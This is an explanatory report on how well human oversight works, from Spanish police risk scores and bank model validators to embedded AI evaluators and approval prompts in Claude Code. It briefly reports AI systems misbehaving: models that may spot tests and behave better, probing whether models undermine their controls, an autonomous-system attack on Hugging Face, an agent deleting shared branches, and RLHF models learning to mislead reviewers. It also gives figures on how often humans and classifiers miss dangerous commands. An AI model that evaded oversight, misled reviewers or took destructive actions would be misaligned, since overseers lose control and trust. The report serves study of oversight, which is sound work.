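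The questionnaire also needs checking, because an override cannot make up for information that nobody collected. More than 80% of the women Eticas interviewed described problems with the questionnaire, and only 35% had learned their score, though the women who agreed to be interviewed may not be typical. A victim is well placed to notice that an officer has misunderstood her, but she can hardly object to a score she has not been told. The 2025 protocol requires officers to tell victims their risk level and the main indicators behind it.

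### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, goes further than asking for better data. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which appeared in its final form in 2022, he surveyed 41 policies and argued that rules of this kind can do harm. The argument runs as follows:

1. Governments rely on human oversight to make risky algorithms acceptable. Some of the policies restrict fully automated decisions, some insist that officials keep discretion, and some require the human's part to be "meaningful".
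2. People cannot reliably do what these policies expect. They miss errors and override correct outputs, and explanations or training don't dependably fix this.
3. The policies therefore provide a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms that would otherwise be hard to defend.
4. They also move responsibility from the people who chose and designed the algorithm to the front-line staff who use it.

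Green concludes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. In Green's view, the public should then have a chance to review the agency's case and reject it.

The second premise is the best supported, but it concerns averages. The child-welfare hotline workers caught many of their tool's errors, and one bail judge in ten improved on the algorithm. A defender of oversight can reply that agencies should design the job better and choose the right people. Green could accept this reply, because making those changes would require the evidence he wants agencies to produce in advance.

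The third premise is harder to test because nobody knows what an agency would have done without an oversight rule. What the algorithm replaces also matters. Before VioGén, protection depended on the experience of whichever officer was on duty, and a flawed score may be better than an inexperienced officer's guess. In that case, the oversight rule has helped to legitimise an improvement. Yet whenever the score fails, the system's defenders can point to the officer's final say, as Agudo expects: "If the system fails, it's a human error."

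Courts can resist the tendency described in the fourth premise. In 2020, González Escarraman's family won a judgment against the Spanish state, rather than the officer who filled in the form, for failing to assess her risk properly and protect her.

Green's remedy has weaknesses too. Public review takes time, while mistakes continue under the old way of deciding, and a committee can approve paperwork as passively as a clerk approves a profile. But Green seems right to put review before use. Spain had used VioGén for 17 years when the minister declared "absolute confidence" in it, and the government had still not published comprehensive data on its effectiveness.

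### Whether officials correct bias or add it

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending, professionals in Italy and Germany followed unfair AI recommendations as readily as fair ones, so their oversight did not prevent the unfair AI's discrimination. Preventing such discrimination is often why legislators want a human in charge. Decisions showed less gender bias with the fair AI, but participants' own prejudices still affected the outcome. These results favour fixing the recommendations first. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

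Officials can also add bias by choosing when to follow the software. Alex Albright studied judges in Kentucky after the state began recommending release without cash bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges overrode that recommendation more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. The study used real decisions, but judges may have seen relevant facts missing from the data.

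Three experiments in the Netherlands by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc had more mixed results. In one, 904 members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, they did not find this pattern. The repeat took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, using a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn to avoid this bias, though it is not known how long the effect lasts.

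### "Meaningful involvement" in data-protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. Even then, the person can generally ask for human intervention and contest the result.

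When a rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an organisation may be tempted to avoid it by adding a person who signs everything. EU data-protection authorities partly closed this gap in 2018 with guidance that human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. An Amsterdam appeal court applied similar reasoning in 2023 when it found that Uber's human review of some driver dismissals was little more than symbolic.

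In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score "draws strongly" on it. A bank that nearly always follows the agency's score therefore cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee send the rejection letter.

For VioGén, the ministry's instruction relies mainly on a separate Spanish law on police data, which implements an EU directive with a similar rule on automated decisions. Officers would pass a test of authority on paper, but their competence and their consideration of all the relevant data would vary by officer and occasion. A 95% acceptance rate would give a court reason to look closely but could not settle the matter.

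The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and an organisation must consider how far profiling determined the result. The government may issue regulations on what makes involvement meaningful.

The Act also changes the consequences of failing the test. Organisations may now take most significant decisions by software alone, provided that they tell people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An organisation now loses less by admitting that its human reviewer does nothing useful, which may reduce the number of people employed only to click "approve". But when someone asks for human intervention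 after a decision, the reviewer will often be just as short of time and information. Neither the British nor the EU test requires evidence that the reviewer improves decisions.

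## Bank model validators and hospital safety officers

Ben Green wants government agencies to show that an algorithm works before they use it. Large US banks have done something similar since 2011 by having validators, specialists who neither built a model nor use it, test it. In English hospitals, clinical safety officers assess software before staff use it. Validators and safety officers both belong mainly to the systemic layer of oversight and leave individual decisions to others. In late 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators can publish much of what they find but cannot stop a model.

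### What a bank's validator does

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, spot money laundering and estimate how much they could lose on their investments. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risk that such models are wrong or that staff misuse them. Bankers know it by the Federal Reserve's reference number, SR 11-7.

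The guidance centres on "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have better incentives if they did not build the model and gain nothing from approving it. They also need enough technical skill to criticise the model and enough influence that someone acts on the criticism. These three conditions correspond closely to the fitting intentions, epistemic access and causal power in Sterz and colleagues' account of an effective overseer.

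For a model that predicts which borrowers will default, a validator would typically:

1. Examine the design and the data behind it. A model built on loans from years of low interest rates may not suit a year of high ones.
2. Check that the software does what its documentation describes and receives the right inputs.
3. Change the inputs slightly to see whether the predictions jump, and compare the model with an alternative.
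4. Compare past predictions with what borrowers actually did, which bankers call back-testing.
5. Repeat the checks while the bank uses the model, with a review at least once a year.

Back-testing can reveal errors that a loan officer would never notice. Suppose the model predicts that 4% of borrowers will default, and the true rate is 5%. An officer who handled 200 of the loans would expect eight defaults and see about ten, a difference that could easily be chance. A validator with records of 50,000 loans would expect 2,000 defaults and find about 2,500, a gap more than ten times the usual random variation. (Borrowers tend to default together in a recession, so a real comparison would be less clear-cut.)

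But the loan officer can notice that an applicant's income is missing a zero, while the validator will probably never see that application. Validators can also approve a sound model that someone later uses for the wrong purpose. Osterrieder writes in lecture slides that this is often the most dangerous kind of model risk.

In a large bank, validators usually report through a head of model risk to the chief risk officer, not to the managers who want to use the model. The 2011 guidance expected validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and take problems to more senior people. It also expected the staff who control model risk to be able to restrict a model's use. They might refuse to approve a model, or approve it only for small loans. The OCC listed limits on a model's use among the ways to manage model risk, along with monitoring its performance and supplementing its results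 with other analysis. A validator's power to block a model therefore comes from the bank's own policy, and senior managers can sometimes grant exceptions.

### The London Whale

Less than a year after the guidance appeared, JPMorgan's validators approved a model that halved the apparent risk of the bank's Chief Investment Office. The office's London traders then lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, bets on whether borrowers will default. Rivals nicknamed one trader the "London Whale" because his positions were so large.

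The model estimated value at risk (VaR), here the loss the office should exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the office was over its VaR limit. According to a US Senate subcommittee's 2013 report, switching to the new model cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million, which brought it back under the limit.

JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that the validators had missed an error in one of the model's formulas, which divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the result was half what it should have been, and prices looked steadier than they were. The model ran on spreadsheets, and someone had to copy data between them by hand. The validators had noticed that this was prone to error, but approved the model on the understanding that the office would improve the process later. They had also required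 only limited back-testing.

Fuller back-testing would probably have exposed an error of that size. If a VaR figure is right, losses should exceed it on about 12 or 13 of a year's 250 trading days. If the figure is half what it should be, and daily gains and losses are normally distributed, losses should exceed it on about 51 days. Even a single month would contain about four such days instead of one.

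Osterrieder summarises the episode as traders modifying the model to reduce the risk they reported. The validators were supposed to stop that, and they had some of what effective challenge requires. They were separate from the traders and skilled enough to see that the process was weak. But they seem to have lacked influence. The task force found some evidence that they had hurried their review under pressure from the office, which wanted to end its limit breach. Afterwards, they had no effective way to make the office keep its promises.

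A better review might not have prevented the losses, because the traders also broke other risk limits and their managers let them continue. But the VaR breach would have remained, so the managers would at least have had that reason to stop them.

### The 2026 guidance and generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) (Federal Reserve number SR 26-2) to replace SR 11-7. It keeps effective challenge in much the same form. Validators still need expertise and enough independence to stay objective, and the Federal Reserve now also refers to their "organizational standing and influence".

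The new guidance applies less widely and has less force. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the FDIC's previous threshold was $1 billion, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC's statement that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The change spares smaller banks work that may not be worth doing, but it probably also weakens validators everywhere, because a validator in a dispute with a profitable trading desk can no longer warn that government examiners will object. A bank that wants its validators to have influence now has to give them more of it through its own rules.

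The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps. The regulators left these models out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker, which argues that bankers must now sort out many of the problems themselves. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply, and that the regulators plan to ask for comments on how banks use AI.

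Some of a validator's methods are hard to apply to these systems. A validator can back-test default predictions against what borrowers did, but to check a language model's summary of a loan file, someone has to read the file and decide whether the summary left out anything important. The summary may also change with the wording of the loan officer's request. A validator could still plant errors in test files, compare summaries with ones that people wrote, and limit the model to small loans until there is more evidence. The regulators may be right that detailed rules would soon be out of date, but banks currently have less specific guidance for these systems than for models they understand better.

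### Clinical safety officers in the NHS

The NHS standard DCB0160 requires hospitals and other care organisations in England to manage the risks to patients from the health software they use, and to appoint a clinical safety officer. A companion standard, DCB0129, requires the software's manufacturer to do the same. The hospital's officer must be an experienced clinician, such as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, with a current professional registration, and must understand risk management.

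Suppose a hospital wants an AI that drafts discharge summaries. Its safety officer starts with the manufacturer's safety documents, then works with clinicians and technical staff to identify what could go wrong on the hospital's wards. They enter each hazard in a log. If the AI might expand an abbreviation wrongly, for example, they record how badly that could hurt a patient, how likely it is, what the hospital will do to prevent it and how much risk remains. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, which sets requirements for suppliers, calls for a log that follows each hazard from detection to monitoring, with a record of every change.

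Before the software goes live, the officer reviews and approves a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. After launch, under a template from the software supplier Concentric Health, the hospital adds new hazards as it identifies them, keeps a log of safety incidents and notifies the supplier. Pavard (2024), in *What is DCB0160?*, explains that this work has to be continuous because poor maintenance or misuse of health software is not always obvious, unlike a fault in most other tools.

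An officer who refuses to approve the safety case can delay a purchase, much as a validator can delay a model. But the hospital's senior managers appoint the officer and are responsible for the decision to go live, so the officer depends on their support. The law does not add much pressure, because health bodies must only "have regard to" the current standard, which is weaker than a duty to comply. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that Parliament has since strengthened the duty to "must comply" and extended it to IT suppliers, and that future versions of the standards will probably use these powers.

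NHS England held a public consultation on the standards from 29 June to 11 September 2026. The current versions date from 2018, before hospitals began to use AI scribes. In 11 focus groups that NHS England ran in 2025, participants wanted the standards to remain mandatory, but every group named AI governance as a gap. Participants also considered the existing compliance checks insufficient. A hospital could therefore have an officer and a hazard log without any outside check on the log's quality.

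It is unclear whether hospitals have enough officers. NHS England refers to "thousands" of trained officers, but that total includes those who work for manufacturers and does not show how many hours each has for the job. A doctor who spends one afternoon a week on safety for 40 systems counts the same as a full-time officer. The focus groups wanted better guidance on resources, which suggests that workload is a concern but does not establish a shortage. A useful survey would record how many systems each hospital's officers cover, how much time they have, and how many systems went live without an approved safety case.

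AI creates two further problems for officers. First, approval given before use goes out of date. NHS England notes that the standards date from a time when developers delivered software in one piece, whereas they now change it in small, frequent steps. If a supplier replaces the language model behind a note-taking tool, the hazard log might still describe the hazards accurately but give the wrong likelihoods for them.

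The second concerns the officer's skills. A bank's validator usually has a background in statistics, whereas a safety officer has one in patient care. A nurse may know how a wrong drug dose would hurt someone but have no training in telling whether an AI's error rate has risen. Safehand (2025), a clinical safety consultancy, lists the officer's professional registration among the issues the revision should settle. Opening the job to data scientists would bring in statistical skill, but they might not recognise which errors are dangerous. Pairing a clinician with an analyst seems better than asking either to do both jobs, if the hospital can pay for it.

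With the right data, an officer can find errors that the doctors using the system miss. In the paediatric trial of AI-drafted discharge summaries, doctors missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations, and no single doctor would have seen enough of them to notice a pattern. An officer who relied on incident reports would not see the pattern either, because doctors report only the errors they notice. To find the missed errors, someone has to check a sample of signed summaries against the patients' records.

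### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers employ their own safety researchers, but outsiders have had few ways to check their work. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the following month that the company had started with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and a place to work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some information.

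*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's September promise, which cites a precedent in banking: regulators sometimes place examiners inside banks alongside the staff. METR's access resembles a bank examiner's more closely than its power does. An examiner works for the government, the bank cannot choose or remove them, and their agency can order the bank to change what it does. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and cannot compel the company to act. It also lacks a bank validator's power to withhold approval.

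OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Their access is narrower. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own safety tests and states that Transluce's access is not "employee-like".

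| Role | Who employs them | Can they block a system? | Can they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank validator | The bank | Usually, under the bank's policy | No, findings stay inside the bank and with its regulators |
| NHS clinical safety officer | The hospital | They can refuse to approve the safety case | Not normally |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | No | Yes, but Anthropic can require redactions |
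| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | No, but they can go to a board committee | Yes, about released models, and OpenAI can request redactions |

Such access can uncover problems that neither users nor outside testers would see. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late for some of the worst risks. A model might cause harm while the company is still using it internally, or the company's monitors might not cover every place where it runs. Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before the final version that outsiders would have tested. Apollo benefits when companies accept this argument, but the argument holds regardless, because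 testing only the finished model cannot find a failure in training.

In its first large study from inside Anthropic, METR investigated how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, which only an insider could do. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the study for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews with staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

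Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe, in general terms, which of them rested on the missing evidence. This is much better than silent editing because readers know where to be cautious, but the public now has to trust METR's judgement much as it previously had to trust Anthropic's.

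Deeper access may make redaction more common, because evaluators who see more confidential information have more that the company will not let them publish. For an earlier review, METR's staff saw only an internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication altogether. Anthropic removed nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

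OpenAI's terms restrict what evaluators can learn as well as what they can publish. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator has access to the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

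Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), let Apollo disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Some rule like this is reasonable because an employee can be wrong, but it also gives OpenAI influence over evidence that might embarrass it. OpenAI may not, however, request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

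The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because Transluce will examine at least one such model and Apollo's case for embedded evaluators rests partly on the danger from models that the public never sees. However, Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes over access or redactions there. OpenAI announced in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The evaluators therefore have a real way to escalate problems, provided the committee is willing to use its power to block a model.

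### Influence without a power to block

Evaluators can still change what a company does. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match changes METR had already reviewed. This resembles effective challenge, since an informed outsider found a weakness and expected a correction. But the correction was to a report that was already months old, whereas a validator can demand changes before a bank uses a model.

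A second case shows where the power to block a model would matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. At a bank, a similar disagreement could keep a model out of use until someone settled it. METR could only publish its view, and by the time it did so in November, the models were almost four months old.

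Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, it has close social ties to the company, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, but the terms do not answer the last point. On staffing, two and a half people working for eleven weeks do about 28 weeks of one person's work, which is little for a company whose research changes monthly. On social ties, METR relies on donations, has a policy to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest, and took no payment from Anthropic for the study apart from free use of its models. Its willingness to contradict Anthropic in public is better evidence of independence than its policy or funding, though it does not show what METR would do if Anthropic threatened to end its access.

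Publicity gives METR some influence of its own. NPR reports that the study of Anthropic's research raised concern about how close companies are to AI that builds better AI, and led to calls for regulation. Bank validators' reports are confidential, so JPMorgan's validators could have refused to approve the VaR model but could not have warned the public about it.

Anthropic or OpenAI could combine the two powers by promising not to use a model, even internally, while a serious objection from an evaluator is unresolved. But the evaluators would need a deadline and someone to hear appeals, or a mistaken objection could hold up a safe model indefinitely. The promise would also give a company that can choose its evaluators more reason to choose agreeable ones, which is why banks do not get to pick their examiners.

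## People who approve the actions of AI agents

A programmer who uses Anthropic's coding software may have seconds to decide whether to let an AI run a command, and may face dozens of such decisions in a day. METR's evaluators, by comparison, had weeks to study how Anthropic does its research.

### How a permission prompt works

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. This definition comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which also reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through the company's public interface for developers. Anthropic's own coding agent is called Claude Code. With permission prompts switched on, a session goes roughly like this:

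1. The user asks for something, such as "clean up old branches". (Branches are parallel versions of the code.)
2. The agent reads the project and decides what to do first.
3. Before the agent runs a command or changes a file, the software pauses and shows the user the proposed action.
4. The user approves the action, rejects it or tells the software to stop asking about similar ones.
5. The agent carries out the action, checks the result and goes on to the next step.

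A prompt to approve an agent's action makes the user an overseer, though often nobody calls them that. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an agent told to delete branches issued a command to delete them on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A user asked to approve that command has the authority to stop it with one keystroke. But they have to recognise that it would affect their colleagues' work, and look closely when they mostly want the job finished.

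### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier article from the company put the figure at 93%. Both figures come from Anthropic's own data, and the company published them while promoting an automatic alternative to the prompts. In both, users rarely rejected a prompt, but a low rejection rate does not prove that they were careless, just as it did not for officials who use risk scores.

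The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. Rejecting a plan may only mean preferring another approach, but it shows that people object when they can judge what they are asked to approve. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it is in plain English and concerns what the user wants, while a command may be a line of code whose effects depend on which server it reaches.

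Anthropic also measured the detection rate directly. It paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic then gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a second AI model, a classifier, decides whether to allow each action.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
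|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier blocked 89% of the commands. Testers caught about one in 20 of the 116 commands it missed, so using both checks together would have raised the total only to 943 commands, or 89.6%.

Real users may do better, because the testers were in a test environment with none of their own code to lose. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue, which fits older research on sustained attention, but testers who clicked through without reading would also have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, which may explain some of it.

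### What experienced users do differently

People who have used Claude Code for longer approve fewer actions by hand. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who have had 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to watching for trouble.

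The Decoder, a technology news site, drew the less flattering conclusion that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, since the interruption rate nearly doubles but 91% of turns still run without interruption. Part of the increase may also arise because users who have switched off approval prompts can stop an action only by interrupting it.

An interruption does not necessarily mean that the user caught an error, either. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data show that users' habits change with experience, but not what share of errors they catch. People who found the agent unhelpful had also probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

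There is better evidence that knowledge of the task helps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions for hard signs of success, such as passing tests. Users rated as novices at their task succeeded by this measure in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

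Expertise here means understanding the problem, which is different from being able to code. An accountant who has never used Python may know which rules a script has to enforce, and a senior engineer may be a beginner in an unfamiliar language. These results are weakened because an AI judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it counted correcting the agent as one sign of expertise. The success rate is also a poor measure of safety, since an agent can complete a task and still expose a password along the way.

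### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of agents makes oversight harder and gradually erodes the skills it requires. Their argument has four steps:

1. Agents need oversight while they run. Nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, and some of its mistakes are irreversible.
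2. Current products make that oversight very hard. The user has to pursue their own goal, follow a fast stream of technical detail and answer repeated requests for approval, all at once.
3. Long use of automation weakens the attention, critical thinking and specialist knowledge that the overseer needs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the better the machine, the less prepared its operator is to take over.
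4. Poor oversight can then make the agents worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training may favour agents whose plans are easy to approve, whether or not the plans are good.

In a typical Claude Code session of about four turns, the agent produces roughly 9,600 words, which would take about 40 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Experts, who are best able to check the work, get more text per instruction than novices do.

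The third step needs more care, because most experiments with programmers measure how well people understand code they have just produced. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computing students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent users built better games but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, the agent users did only slightly better, and that was because they started with better code.

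Looking for errors is closer to an overseer's job. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 people write one short program themselves and produce another with an AI chatbot. They then planted faults in both, such as a reversed condition or a number that was off by one. Participants found 11% more of the faults in the code they had written themselves and finished 20% faster. The difference is modest and the group was small, but people who had relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

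People also remember less of the work they do with AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who worked alone could accurately recall a line of their code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who used AI. However, an overseer doesn't need to remember code word for word, and the AI users scored higher on the programming.

None of these experiments followed people for long enough to show that they lost a skill they once had. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) came closer with a study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

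Mitchell and colleagues sum up their case as "oversight degrades the overseer", but this evidence doesn't fully support that claim. The harm seems to come from handing over the work, and careful checking may protect against it. Among the agent users Balepur and colleagues studied, those who accepted edits automatically understood their code less well. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 15 people in which frequent verification was associated with much better understanding. Both findings are correlations, and better programmers may check more, but they suggest that a company should worry most about overseers who have stopped checking the agent's work.

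Balepur and colleagues also found that novices using an agent submitted code as accurate as stronger programmers' code but understood it less. A manager who picks reviewers by the quality of their recent work could therefore choose people who cannot review. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) adds that people may recognise the limits of AI-generated code and still lack the skill to address them.

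Mitchell and colleagues present the fourth step as a warning about what might happen, and an earlier experiment makes it plausible. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that a model trained on human approval got better at convincing people with limited time that its answers were right, but no better at the tasks. The people in that experiment had not lost any skill, so the problem would presumably be worse if overseers' skills did decline.

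Anthropic's figures show that users adapt to agents mainly by approving less, and nobody has shown that they catch more problems. Some people object that users will learn to judge agents' actions as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a plan.

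The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include showing related actions together for one review, rotating overseers, having them regularly do the work without AI, and planting known errors to see who catches them. Planted errors would measure the share of errors that overseers catch, as they would in Utah's pilots. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the practice is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could misuse the results in performance reviews. Most of the evidence for the remedies comes from other kinds of automation, so their effect on people who oversee agents still needs testing.

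### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

A company whose junior staff cannot reliably check an agent's work could give the job to senior staff. Amazon reportedly did this in March 2026, after several outages on its shopping site. Fortune (2026) describes an email in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, reportedly planned new safeguards, including a requirement that junior and mid-level engineers get more senior engineers to sign off on their AI-assisted changes.

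Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that only one of the outages involved AI, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about them.

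Amazon does seem to have tightened review in some form. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes internal documents that set out extra approvals, documentation and automated checks for about 335 critical systems. The accounts are easier to reconcile if these rules applied to every important change, whether a person or an AI wrote it. In its statement to the magazine, Amazon denied only that junior and mid-level engineers needed senior approval for *every* AI-assisted change.

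A senior engineer who knew that the wiki was out of date might have prevented the outage that involved AI, but another, equally senior, could have read the same page and approved the change. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) concludes from a study of professional developers that working well with AI is a trainable skill that does not reliably come with seniority. A company would probably do better to send each change to someone who knows the affected system, even if someone more senior is available.

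### The queue for senior reviewers

Able reviewers are scarce, and agents increase the amount of work that needs them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that large organisations were short of review capacity even before agents began to write code. If N changes a day need sign-off, each takes t hours to review, and S reviewers can each spare H hours a day, they can keep up only if

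N × t ≤ S × H

Suppose 60 junior and mid-level engineers each produce two AI-assisted changes a day, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing all 120 changes would take 40 hours. Ten senior engineers who can each spare two hours a day can review only 60. The backlog grows by 60 changes a day and reaches 1,200 after 20 working days.

No company would let that happen. The seniors could clear the queue by spending ten minutes on each change instead of 20, and the company's records would still show a senior's signature on every change. Or they could give up four hours a day to review, but they would have less time for their own work, including the practice that keeps their skills up.

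The company could instead require sign-off only for critical systems, which is closer to what Amazon's documents describe. If 40% of the changes affect such systems, the seniors have 48 to review, which takes 16 of their 20 hours. But changes don't arrive evenly, and waiting times rise steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. In the standard model of a single reviewer with random arrivals and variable review times, a change waits on average

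u/(1 − u) × the average review time

where u is the share of the reviewer's available time that is taken. At 80%, the wait is four reviews, or 80 minutes of reviewing time. At 95%, it is 19 reviews, or more than six hours. A team that shares one queue would wait less, but the pattern is the same.

Agents can quickly use up the spare capacity. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. That increase would turn the 48 critical changes into 60 and fill all 20 hours, and the queue of unreviewed changes then tends to grow without limit. Roytburg reports that Amazon had laid off about 30,000 corporate employees between October 2025 and January 2026. It is unclear how many of them could have reviewed code, but the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers.

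The supply of reviewers may also shrink. Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who use agents from the start of their careers will never build the knowledge that oversight requires. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students with more coding knowledge understood their programs better even when an agent had written them. A company that lets agents do all of its junior engineers' work may therefore have fewer capable senior engineers in ten years.

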